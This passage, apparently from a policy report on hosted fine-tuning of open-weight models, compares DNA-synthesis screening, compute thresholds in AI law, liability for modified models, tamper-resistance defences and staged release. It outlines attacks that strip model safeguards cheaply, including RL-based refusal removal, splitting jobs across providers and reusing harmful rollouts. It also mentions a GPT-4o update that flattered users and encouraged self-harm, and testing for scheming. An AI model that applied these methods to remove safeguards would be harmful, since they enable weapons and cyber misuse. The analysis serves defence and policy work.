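Research grants are the part of this market that most resembles federally funded biology. Thinking Machines Lab already chooses which safety researchers receive Tinker credits, so it could require a short risk-mitigation plan with each application with little extra work. A university committee set up under the 2026 policy could also review fine-tuning projects by the university's scientists, though the policy doesn't require this for purely computational work.

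A provider that reviews its paying customers' projects would also have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from each job it approves. The biology rules bar committee members with conflicts and send the final review to a body outside the funding agency. Several providers could similarly share an independent panel, which would also spread the cost of hiring virologists.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

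Companies that make DNA have a problem closer to a fine-tuning provider's. A customer sends a genetic sequence over the internet, and the company makes the molecule and ships it to them. Most orders are harmless, but a few could supply part of a dangerous virus.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that researchers built poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and that private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s that DNA companies could use voluntarily. The public learned of the risk in 2006, when journalists from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a home address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests that the incident may have helped push governments and companies to act.

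Screening covers the product and the customer. Software compares the ordered DNA with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, called sequences of concern. If it finds a match, the company checks whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the sequence. Under the 2024 federal framework, as summarised in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, companies also had to report suspicious orders and keep records, but they attested to their own compliance.

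On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with one that includes outside checks. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two Nuclear Threat Initiative staff members, describes how it will work. Anyone who buys synthetic DNA with federal life-science funding must use an approved supplier. The supplier must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to see whether the screening works. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

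Some laboratories have benchtop machines that print DNA on site. New machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The policy is weaker on machines already in laboratories. Gronvall, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), notes that the government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them to.

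In the same report, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that a malicious buyer could order short fragments from several companies and join them. Gronvall points out that there are other ways to alter DNA and that the policy applies only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but isn't sure NIST will have the money to do its part.

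NTI's main objection is that the rule covers only buyers with federal funding, a limit that DURC review shares. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they compete with suppliers that do. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address this gap, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening, and NTI says major American DNA companies have endorsed a law for the whole market.

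### Why DNA screening fits better

| | DURC-style review | DNA screening | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first check | The researcher | The seller | The provider |
| What the check covers | A research plan | A sequence and its buyer | A training job and its customer |
| When it happens | Before funding | Before the company makes the DNA | Before or during training |
| Main sanction | Loss of federal money | No sale, and loss of federal money | No service |
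| Ways round it | Private funding, a false declaration | An unscreened seller, short fragments, an older machine | Another provider, the customer's own GPU |

DNA screening is the better precedent because it happens at the point of sale, where an honest laboratory and an anonymous buyer both have to place an order. It can also be fast, since software clears most orders and people examine only the rest. A fine-tuning provider could work in much the same way by screening jobs automatically and sending the few that match both lists to a reviewer. DURC-style review would then be useful as a second stage, with a deadline of a day or two instead of 90 days.

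The customer check needs almost no change for fine-tuning. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes government guidance that recommends verifying each recipient of a dangerous sequence, including the end user, and recording each transfer. A fine-tuning provider could apply the same rule to resellers and to customers who want to publish a checkpoint from a reviewed project.

The product check is harder to copy. A DNA company can compare an order with the genome of a known virus, but there is no equivalent catalogue of dangerous training jobs. A fine-tuning provider could collect known attacks and compare new jobs with them, but it would miss new methods far more often than a DNA screener misses smallpox.

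Customers can split an order between sellers in both markets. A customer could have one fine-tuning provider train an add-on that improves a model's virology and another train one that stops the model refusing, then add both to the same base model at home. The combination may work less well than a single training run, but each provider would see only half of the two-part trigger. DNA companies have the same problem with short fragments, and in both markets the remedy is for sellers to share information about suspicious customers.

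DNA synthesis and fine-tuning differ most in how easily people can do them at home. Few people own a DNA synthesiser, and new ones will block unauthorised jobs, whereas many people own a gaming card that can fine-tune a small model with no such restriction. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requiring screening for access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt it. A similar rule might influence foreign fine-tuning providers, but it wouldn't affect customers who do the training themselves.

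Most proposals to bring AI into these systems have concerned what AI designs, not how people train it. NTI proposes that NIST test screening services on AI-designed sequences, which might be dangerous without closely resembling anything in the database. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), makes separate recommendations for general-purpose AI models, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. The voluntary guidance in the 2024 policy came closest to DURC review for AI models, but it ended when the government replaced that policy.

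People worried about AI have a further reason to support DNA screening, because it works the same way whether a customer trained a virology model on Tinker, on a rented GPU or not at all. Anyone who wants to build a virus from a model's design still needs the DNA. Screening does nothing about cyberattacks, however, because a modified model can cause that kind of harm without physical supplies.

Fine-tuning providers could borrow the DNA industry's way of measuring success. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate buyers should still get their DNA cheaply and easily, and a malicious buyer shouldn't be able to tell which companies might let an order through.

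A government institute or an industry group could test fine-tuning providers in the same way, by opening ordinary accounts and submitting known attacks mixed with harmless jobs that look suspicious. Good first tests would be Huang and colleagues' $20 attack, which a provider should block, and the vaccine assistant, which it should allow.

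## Compute thresholds and legal duties for modified models

Unlike a provider, which can decide for itself which training jobs to review, a law has to state in advance whom it covers. Most laws on advanced AI do this with thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A customer can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a few dollars, using an amount of compute tens of thousands to millions of times below these thresholds.

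### Why lawmakers count operations

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission couldn't produce a precise list of the abilities such a model must have, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute instead. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The Commission calls this number an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

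For many language models, the estimate is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each weight should change takes another four.

Under the EU AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can produce language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The company responsible must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

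A regulator can check a compute estimate against the number of GPUs and the hours they ran, which is much easier than establishing whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

### One fine-tuning run in operations

Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. With 41 billion parameters in use per token, that took about

$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

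operations. The $308.70 example run on Tinker also has to generate its 30 million tokens, which adds two operations per parameter for each:

$$(2 + 6) \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{6}) \approx 10^{19}$$

The run uses about a millionth of the compute used for pretraining, which is probably an overestimate. The pretraining figure leaves out the reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines Lab did on Inkling before release. LoRA also skips about a third of the training operations because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights.

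Under the AI Act, the "provider" of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This is usually the developer, not the company that runs a fine-tuning service. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

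For Inkling, a third is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 370,000 times the example run. That many runs would cost about $114 million on Tinker. The three-server setup for Inkling would take about ten years at half its peak speed to do the same work.

Choosing a smaller model makes little difference, because the number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The Commission set a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Huang and colleagues' $20 attack on GPT-OSS-20B took about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 1/48,000 of the lower threshold.

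Choosing a smaller fraction wouldn't fix this. The $20 attack used about a fourteenth of the operations in the example run, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover most customers with ordinary business projects. Adding a provider's jobs together wouldn't help much either. If all 10,000 training jobs from Prime Intellect's beta had been as large as the example run, they would have totalled 10²³ operations, which is still only a thirty-seventh of the threshold.

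### Whom the EU rule might cover

The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion in 2025 and described it as "primarily forward-looking". While the guidelines were still a draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the EU's AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

Large companies could reach the threshold soon. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that training after pretraining may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1. If another company had done that work on a finished base model, it would have used two thirds as much compute as the original training (40/60), which is twice the threshold. The rule may therefore eventually cover AI companies that build their products on someone else's open weights, but it will still miss small customers.

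A company that crosses the compute threshold has fairly light duties for most models. It must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the testing and security duties for the modified version.

The Commission seems unlikely to bring a case against a $20 customer, since it writes in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become legal providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above the one-third compute threshold. In principle, it could still pursue a much smaller fine-tuning job, because the threshold is only indicative and removing a model's safeguards arguably changes its systemic risk. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

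The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses and banned some AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm summary, lists no change to the rule on modified models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models. It may not do so often, since the AI Office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

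### California and New York

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its lower threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10²⁵ operations on an already covered model, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The example run used about 3 million times fewer operations. Inkling wouldn't have counted as a covered model anyway, because its pretraining took about a ninth of the required 10²⁶ operations.

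After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a working group whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025. The California Assembly's analysis describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. It applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by dividing its training into stages. Counting fine-tuning makes no practical difference to a Tinker customer, because adding 10¹⁹ operations to Inkling's 1.1 × 10²⁵ leaves the total almost unchanged and below the threshold.

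New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows California's law. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the act has the same compute threshold as California's and also counts later fine-tuning toward it.

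| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Example run on Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for modifiers | In force | More than a third of the original training | 370,000 times too small |
| SB 1047, for fine-tuned models | Vetoed | 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning on a covered model | 3 million times too small, and Inkling isn't covered |
| SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations in total | Total is about a ninth of the threshold |
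| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations in total | Total is about a ninth of the threshold |

California's lawmakers recognized this gap in the text of *California SB 53* (2025), which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might require further legislation. Inkling, one of the largest open-weight models on Tinker, falls below the threshold, so most of the models that customers fine-tune there probably do too.

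### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose a customer uses Tinker to remove GPT-OSS-20B's safeguards and sells the modified model to a company that makes a health app. The app gives a user dangerous advice, and the user ends up in hospital. OpenAI developed the original model, Thinking Machines Lab ran the training, the customer wrote the reward function, and the app company made the modified model available to the public.

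The AI Act does not make clear who is responsible for the modified model. OpenAI is the legal provider of the original, and the customer is far below the threshold for becoming the legal provider of the modified version. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines name anyone responsible for smaller modifications. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, even if that provider had no part in the change.

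That would be hard to apply to open weights, because OpenAI doesn't know who has downloaded GPT-OSS-20B or what they have done to it. Hacker and Holweg argue that the original developer shouldn't have duties for a modification it often doesn't know about. If they are right, nobody has to update the model's documentation or test what the customer made.

Hosted services make it harder to decide who modified a model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies involved in AI into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles when it trains GPT-OSS-20B, because it carries out the fine-tuning but doesn't choose what the model learns. In a footnote about fine-tuning through an API, the European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who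 modified a model. On Tinker, the company stores the weights, while the customer directs every update and can download the result.

If the customer had started with Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab would be both the developer and the host. The Commission might then treat the company as having modified its own model, in which case its continuing duties for Inkling would extend to the customer's version. A service that fine-tunes its own models could therefore have more legal duties than one that offers only other companies' models.

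The app company's duties are clearer because they depend on what it does with the model. For example, it must tell users they are talking to an AI. If a company uses a general model for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system regardless of how much compute it used. Most duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2, 2027.

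### Licences and lawsuits

A developer can forbid dangerous modifications in its licence. The AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from documentation duties, and the European Commission accepts that a licence can qualify for this exemption even if it restricts uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety. A developer can also verify users before they download the model, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate against people from particular countries. Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, whatever their licence.

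Licence terms and terms of service are agreements between companies and their users, so they do little for the person in hospital. If the customer broke OpenAI's licence, OpenAI could decide whether to sue. Thinking Machines Lab could close the customer's account, but this wouldn't delete the app company's copy.

The injured user would have to rely on liability law. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI models, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data. Hacker and Holweg explain that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as a new manufacturer. A criminal who keeps the modified model for personal use wouldn't count as one, because they haven't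 put it on the market.

Whether a cheap fine-tune counts as a "substantial" modification is uncertain. Hacker and Holweg argue that the term should mean the same in the directive as in the AI Act, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act automatically becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. They favour a test based on risk as well as compute. If courts adopted the shared meaning but kept the Commission's one-third threshold, the customer who stripped GPT-OSS-20B would fall outside both laws.

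Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability by giving the original and modified models the same test. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier alone is liable. If the original also produces it in a significant share of cases, the developer is liable, and if the modification made an existing problem worse, both may be. Under this test, Huang and colleagues' before-and-after ratings of GPT-OSS-20B would be strong evidence that the customer is liable. The result would be different for a model that already complied with most harmful requests before fine-tuning.

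A developer might still be at fault for making its safeguards too easy to remove. Hacker and Holweg cite *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, a 1995 Ohio case in which the court held that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. After several published attacks, OpenAI could hardly call the removal of safeguards unforeseeable. It could reply that no available design would have prevented the removal, and a court would then have to decide whether releasing the weights was itself unreasonable.

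Fine-tuning services could also face ordinary negligence claims. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it failed to act after learning about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to language models and to the companies that fine-tune them. By that reasoning, a provider that kept serving a modified model after a credible complaint would have a weak defense. The rule might also discourage monitoring, since a provider that never looks at its customers' jobs knows less that a court could hold against it.

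The EU planned a separate directive to help with claims about AI under national law, but the Commission withdrew it. A claimant therefore still has to find the customer and connect the injury to the modification. Even if the claimant succeeds, a customer who spent $20 on an attack may be unable to pay damages.

### Other ways to set the trigger

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong with a modification. If the review found a major risk, the modifier would become the legal provider regardless of compute. They would normally count changing a model's weights to weaken its refusals as a substantial modification, so the $20 attack would be covered. The drawback is that modifiers would assess themselves. A malicious customer would skip the review, and an honest company could do it and still miss accidental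 damage of the kind Yong and Bach found.

A law could instead use a capability threshold, with duties for any model that scores above a certain level on tests of dangerous skills. This comes closer to measuring the danger, and the European Commission has left open using benchmarks later. But the tests are disputed, and their fixed cost would burden small customers most. A $100 evaluation would add about a third to the price of the example run and cost five times as much as a $20 job.

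Capability tests are also poorly suited to safeguard removal, which mostly exposes knowledge the model already had. It would make more sense to test the base model once, with its refusals suppressed, and apply stricter rules to every fine-tuning job on a model that scores too high. The developer could pay for that test and spread the cost over thousands of jobs. However, the test would miss a customer who adds a new dangerous skill to a model that passed.

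Legislators could also name the harms that concern them. SB 53 already defines catastrophic risk this way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The definition includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The law applies this definition only to models above its compute threshold, but a law on fine-tuning could drop that condition.

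The EU's new ban on "nudifier" apps has no compute threshold. Mayer Brown explains that it covers people who use an AI system to make the banned images and companies that sell one without reasonable measures to prevent this. The rule is workable partly because a regulator can recognise the banned output. An answer about viruses is harder to classify, since it could help either a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. A rule limited to particular subjects would also not cover attacks like Microsoft's, which used a single mild prompt.

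Counting users would be simpler. A duty that applied to each modified model would begin once the model had, for example, 10,000 users. This would suit harms that grow with a product's popularity, such as bad medical advice from an app, but it would miss an attacker who is the model's only user.

For fine-tuning services, a threshold based on the number of customers works better than one based on compute. A law could require any service with more than 1,000 customers to keep records and test for known attacks, whatever the size of each job. Regulators would then deal with a small number of companies instead of everyone who trains a model. New York has made a similar choice for developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment now uses revenue instead of compute to decide which frontier developers have additional duties. However, a customer threshold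 would exempt small services, and a customer who wanted to avoid the checks could move to one of them. Lawmakers could prevent that by covering every company that sells fine-tuning, but this would burden start-ups with only a few customers.

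## Resistant models, checkpoint downloads and staged release

Laws and provider checks apply to companies and their customers. A developer can also change the model itself so that removing its safeguards takes more work, wherever the customer trains it. The developer has to do this before publishing the weights, because it can't alter copies already downloaded.

### Filtering the pretraining data

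A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens of text. If the developer removes documents on a subject such as culturing dangerous viruses from that text, the model may never learn the subject, so an attacker who removes its refusals would get little useful information about it. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which is the main reason to filter so early.

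Filtering should especially hinder attackers who use reinforcement learning, because rewarding correct virology answers achieves little if the model never produces any. The attacker would first have to teach the missing subject from documents or worked examples, which take expertise to collect and which the provider of a hosted service could see. Giving the model a browser is easier, since it can then look up what it never learned. Wallace and colleagues attributed part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to the browser.

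Filtering training data has had mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also Wallace and colleagues' finding that one version of filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. Removing a whole scientific field seems to last better than removing a niche topic. It also lasts better than trying to filter out a tendency such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, presumably because models don't learn to comply from any particular set of documents. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case, because the same text often teaches both attack and defence.

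Filtering takes fairly little computing. One multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model, although it also threw out many harmless documents. For Inkling, 1% would be about 10²³ operations, as much as 11,000 of the $308.70 example runs. A filter reads the data once however large the model is, so its share of the computing should fall as models grow, unless larger models need stricter filtering because they learn more from each document. However, a developer may not discover that the filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

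Thinking Machines Lab also raises the concern that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the filter removed. Through its grant programme, the company invites researchers to build filters that recognise hazardous text even when someone has paraphrased or disguised it. It suggests testing these filters by fine-tuning the filtered model and measuring how much dangerous skill the model can still gain.

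### Reward Neutralization

Reward Neutralization tries to protect a model's refusals rather than remove knowledge, as filtering does. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) aims to remove the small differences between refusals that a hostile reward function exploits. In one of its examples, a model without this defense refused to help someone break into wireless networks at step 1 of the fine-tuning attack. At step 10 it still refused but added a few tips, and by step 20 it was listing methods.

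To prevent this, the developer runs GRPO before release with its own reward function. This function gives the highest scores to short refusals that contain almost no information and deducts points for any explanation or technical detail, even in a refusal. An attacker who later samples 16 answers to a harmful request should get 16 nearly identical refusals, leaving little for the attacker's reward function to reinforce.

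Cao trained three models this way, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training used 60 to 80 prompts for each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and the new behaviour settled after 60 to 80 steps. Cao then attacked the models for 200 steps, using 20 new prompts per subject. The defended models stayed at or below 2 on a 10-point harm scale, while ordinary models reached 7 to 9 within 50 steps.

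The defence depends on how rarely the refusals differ, not on how small the differences are. Suppose that one answer in a group of $G$ scores $d$ points more than the others, which all score the same. Measured from the others' score, the mean is $d/G$ and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so GRPO gives the odd answer an advantage of

$$\hat{A} = \frac{d - d/G}{d\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

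Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference in reward. If 15 answers in a group of 16 score the same, a refusal that reveals one useful detail gets an advantage of about +3.87, the same as a complete harmful answer would. The defended models must therefore have produced very few such refusals, although the attack sampled at least 3,200 answers. Small disclosures matter less if the attacker subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Tinker's arithmetic tutorial. A detail that raised the reward by 0.1 points would then give an advantage of only 0.094.

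Cao calls the result a constructive proof that robust defence is achievable, which is a strong claim for tests on three small models. The experiment stopped at 200 steps, so it shows only that the attack takes at least four times as long as on an ordinary model. That would raise the cost of a $20 attack to at least $80, and the true figure may be far higher. The model that rated the harm also supplied the attacker's reward, so part of the ordinary models' rise to harm scores of 7–9 could come from answers that scored well without being much use to a criminal.

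The attack also used only reinforcement learning. A customer who first fine-tuned the model on a few compliant answers might restore the variety that GRPO needs. The protection covers only one subject at a time, while Microsoft's single-prompt attack weakened refusals on every subject it tested. Curt refusals would also make the model less helpful to ordinary users. A nurse who asks about a toxic chemical, for example, would not learn why the model refused or where else to look.

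### TokenBuncher

Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, go after the same weakness by reducing the randomness in a model's answers to harmful requests. They measure it as entropy, which for the next token is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is 0.056, and the model will write nearly the same thing every time. With nothing to compare, reinforcement learning stalls.

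Simply minimising entropy on a set of harmful requests didn't carry over to new ones. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning for the defence too, with low entropy as the reward, so that the model was trained on its own answers and on more unusual cases.

The second part of the method, the Token Noiser, is meant to make the model useless for harmful tasks if an attacker gets past the first part. When a request is harmful, it adds a little random noise to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. A normal answer hardly ever uses those tokens, so the noise does little damage. But an attack shifts probability from the refusal to other tokens, which amplifies the noise. The model then loses its ability to do the harmful task, even though it no longer refuses.

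Across three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, TokenBuncher cut the average harm score after an attack by 52.4%. Two older defences, RepNoise and CTRAP, cut it by 2.7% and 10.1%. On a test of complex harmful tasks that need specialist knowledge, the attacked models were less accurate after the attack than before it. Performance fell by 0.3% on both ordinary tasks and creative ones, where variety matters most.

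A cut of about half still leaves many harmful answers, though the noise should make them less competent. Feng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, including one who rewarded the model for high entropy, and report that the defence still worked. Against an attacker who starts with supervised fine-tuning, they propose combining TokenBuncher with a defence built for that, such as SEAM. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) has since found in tests that published defences, including SEAM, can be fragile.

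Defences of this kind are unlikely to be permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Raising the cost from $20 to $200 would stop hardly anyone who meant harm, but raising it to $20,000, or making the attacker assemble a specialist dataset, would stop many.

### Whether developers use these methods

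Feng and colleagues expect the developer to install the defence before it publishes a model's weights or opens a fine-tuning API, and they give Tinker as an example. A provider that hosts another company's model could harden its own copy. But it would then be selling a version of Qwen that differs from the public one, and an attacker who was refused could still train the original.

Developers have been slow to adopt tamper-resistant safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded that OpenAI had released its gpt-oss models without them. Thinking Machines Lab lists tamper-resistant training among the open problems it will fund, and says that even evidence that it can't work would be useful. Customers of hosted services today therefore mostly train models without this protection, and those already released will stay unprotected.

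A hardened model might also frustrate honest customers. If the developer had hardened it on everything to do with viruses, a biotech company's attempt to train away needless refusals might have no effect, and the company wouldn't know whether the hardening or its own reward function was the cause. The 0.3% losses that Feng and colleagues report are for ordinary and creative tasks, which are very different from virology.

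### What leaves with a checkpoint

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could take down the download page, but existing copies would keep working.

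A fine-tuning provider is in the same position with each checkpoint it trains. While the checkpoint is on its servers, the provider can correct mistakes it missed during training. After a download, the provider has only its records.

| What the provider wants to do | Copy on its servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model again when researchers publish a new attack | Yes | Only if it kept a duplicate, and only to learn what it let go |
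| Filter requests or add a safety reminder | Yes | No |
| See what people use the model for | Yes | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No |
| Link the model to a customer | Yes | Perhaps, if investigators recover the file and the records still exist |

Refusing downloads is less effective than the table might suggest, at least when the base model is public. A Tinker customer receives every rollout in order to score it, so someone who has trained a model to answer harmful requests already has a file of harmful answers. They could use those answers for supervised fine-tuning of the base model on another machine, and would lose only the $20 and some time.

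A ban on downloads works much better for a closed model, because a LoRA add-on is useless without the base weights. Developers of closed models have still been cautious about offering fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute, in November 2025 Anthropic offered supervised fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock.

For open-weight models, a provider could allow downloads but hold each checkpoint, including those from the middle of a run, until it passes a safety test. Most businesses could wait an hour for a test, and some would want to know if their accounting assistant had stopped refusing to help with fraud. The test would miss hidden triggers but catch crude attacks and most accidents.

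It would be harder to win support for an outright ban on checkpoint downloads. Sacra's business analysis *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights* describes downloadable checkpoints as part of what Tinker sells and argues that companies of this kind make money from convenience and control, not from hiding weights. A hospital or bank that must run its model on its own premises would have no use for a checkpoint it couldn't download.

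### Releasing a model in stages

A company that develops a model and also hosts its fine-tuning can postpone the problem by keeping the weights private at first. Thinking Machines Lab set out this approach on July 31, 2026, two weeks after publishing the weights of Inkling. Under the policy, the company assesses whether the model is safe, including with its guardrails removed, and whether the rest of the world is ready for it. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once maintainers have fixed those flaws.

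The policy describes several kinds of access that a developer can grant before publishing the weights.

- Selected defenders use the model first, to find and patch weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small group of trusted organisations before any public release.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build better protection. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair vulnerabilities.
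- Vetted safety researchers examine the weights directly and try to break the safeguards, much as car makers crash their own cars.
- The public uses it under monitoring, so that the developer can see how people misuse it while it can still react.

Hosted fine-tuning is a stage between ordinary use and public weights. The company accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than prompting alone, but argues that it gives users most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still cut them off. A staged release doesn't have to end with public weights, but a model held back this year might be safe to publish later if defences improve.

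Before releasing Inkling, the company used three outside testers besides FAR.AI. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research checked for scheming and sabotage.

The policy doesn't yet contain the rules that would make it binding. The company had not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage, how much uncertainty to tolerate, or what should halt a release. It promised a fuller framework with stop conditions. Until it publishes one, outsiders can see that a model passed through a stage, but they can't tell what would have kept the model at that stage.

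### Four days in November

Inkling 2 Small was the first real trial of the policy. Thinking Machines launched it with closed weights on Thursday, November 5, 2026. Customers could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker, but they couldn't download their checkpoints until the company published the weights. It planned to do so the following week, after outside testers had finished. The price-comparison site ModelIndex lists the model as open-weight from Monday, November 9, so the hosted-only stage lasted four days, including a weekend.

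| Model | First public appearance | Weights released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15, 2026 | July 15, 2026 | None |
| Inkling-Small | July 15, 2026 (preview) | July 30, 2026 | 15 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 days |

The dates for Inkling-Small come from Axios and from Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Axios reported in July that the weights would be released after testing.

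The company was sensible to hold back the checkpoints along with the weights. Otherwise a customer could have removed the model's refusals on Thursday, downloaded the add-on, and merged it with the public weights on Monday. But the company had promised to make checkpoints downloadable when it released the weights, so the same customer could have downloaded the add-on on Monday instead. The delay helps only if the provider uses it to examine what customers have trained.

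In four days, testers could run dozens of known attacks on the model and see which of the provider's alarms went off, since Inkling 2 Small's own fine-tuning project on another model took a little over four hours. Ordinary customers' jobs would quickly show whether training on mathematics or programming accidentally weakens the model's refusals, because that kind of damage is common.

Deliberate misuse is much rarer and would probably need a longer stage. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one job in 1,000 is malicious and the provider's check catches 90% of those. If customers ran 1,000 jobs during the hosted stage, the chance of catching none would be

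$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.9)^{1000} \approx 0.41$$

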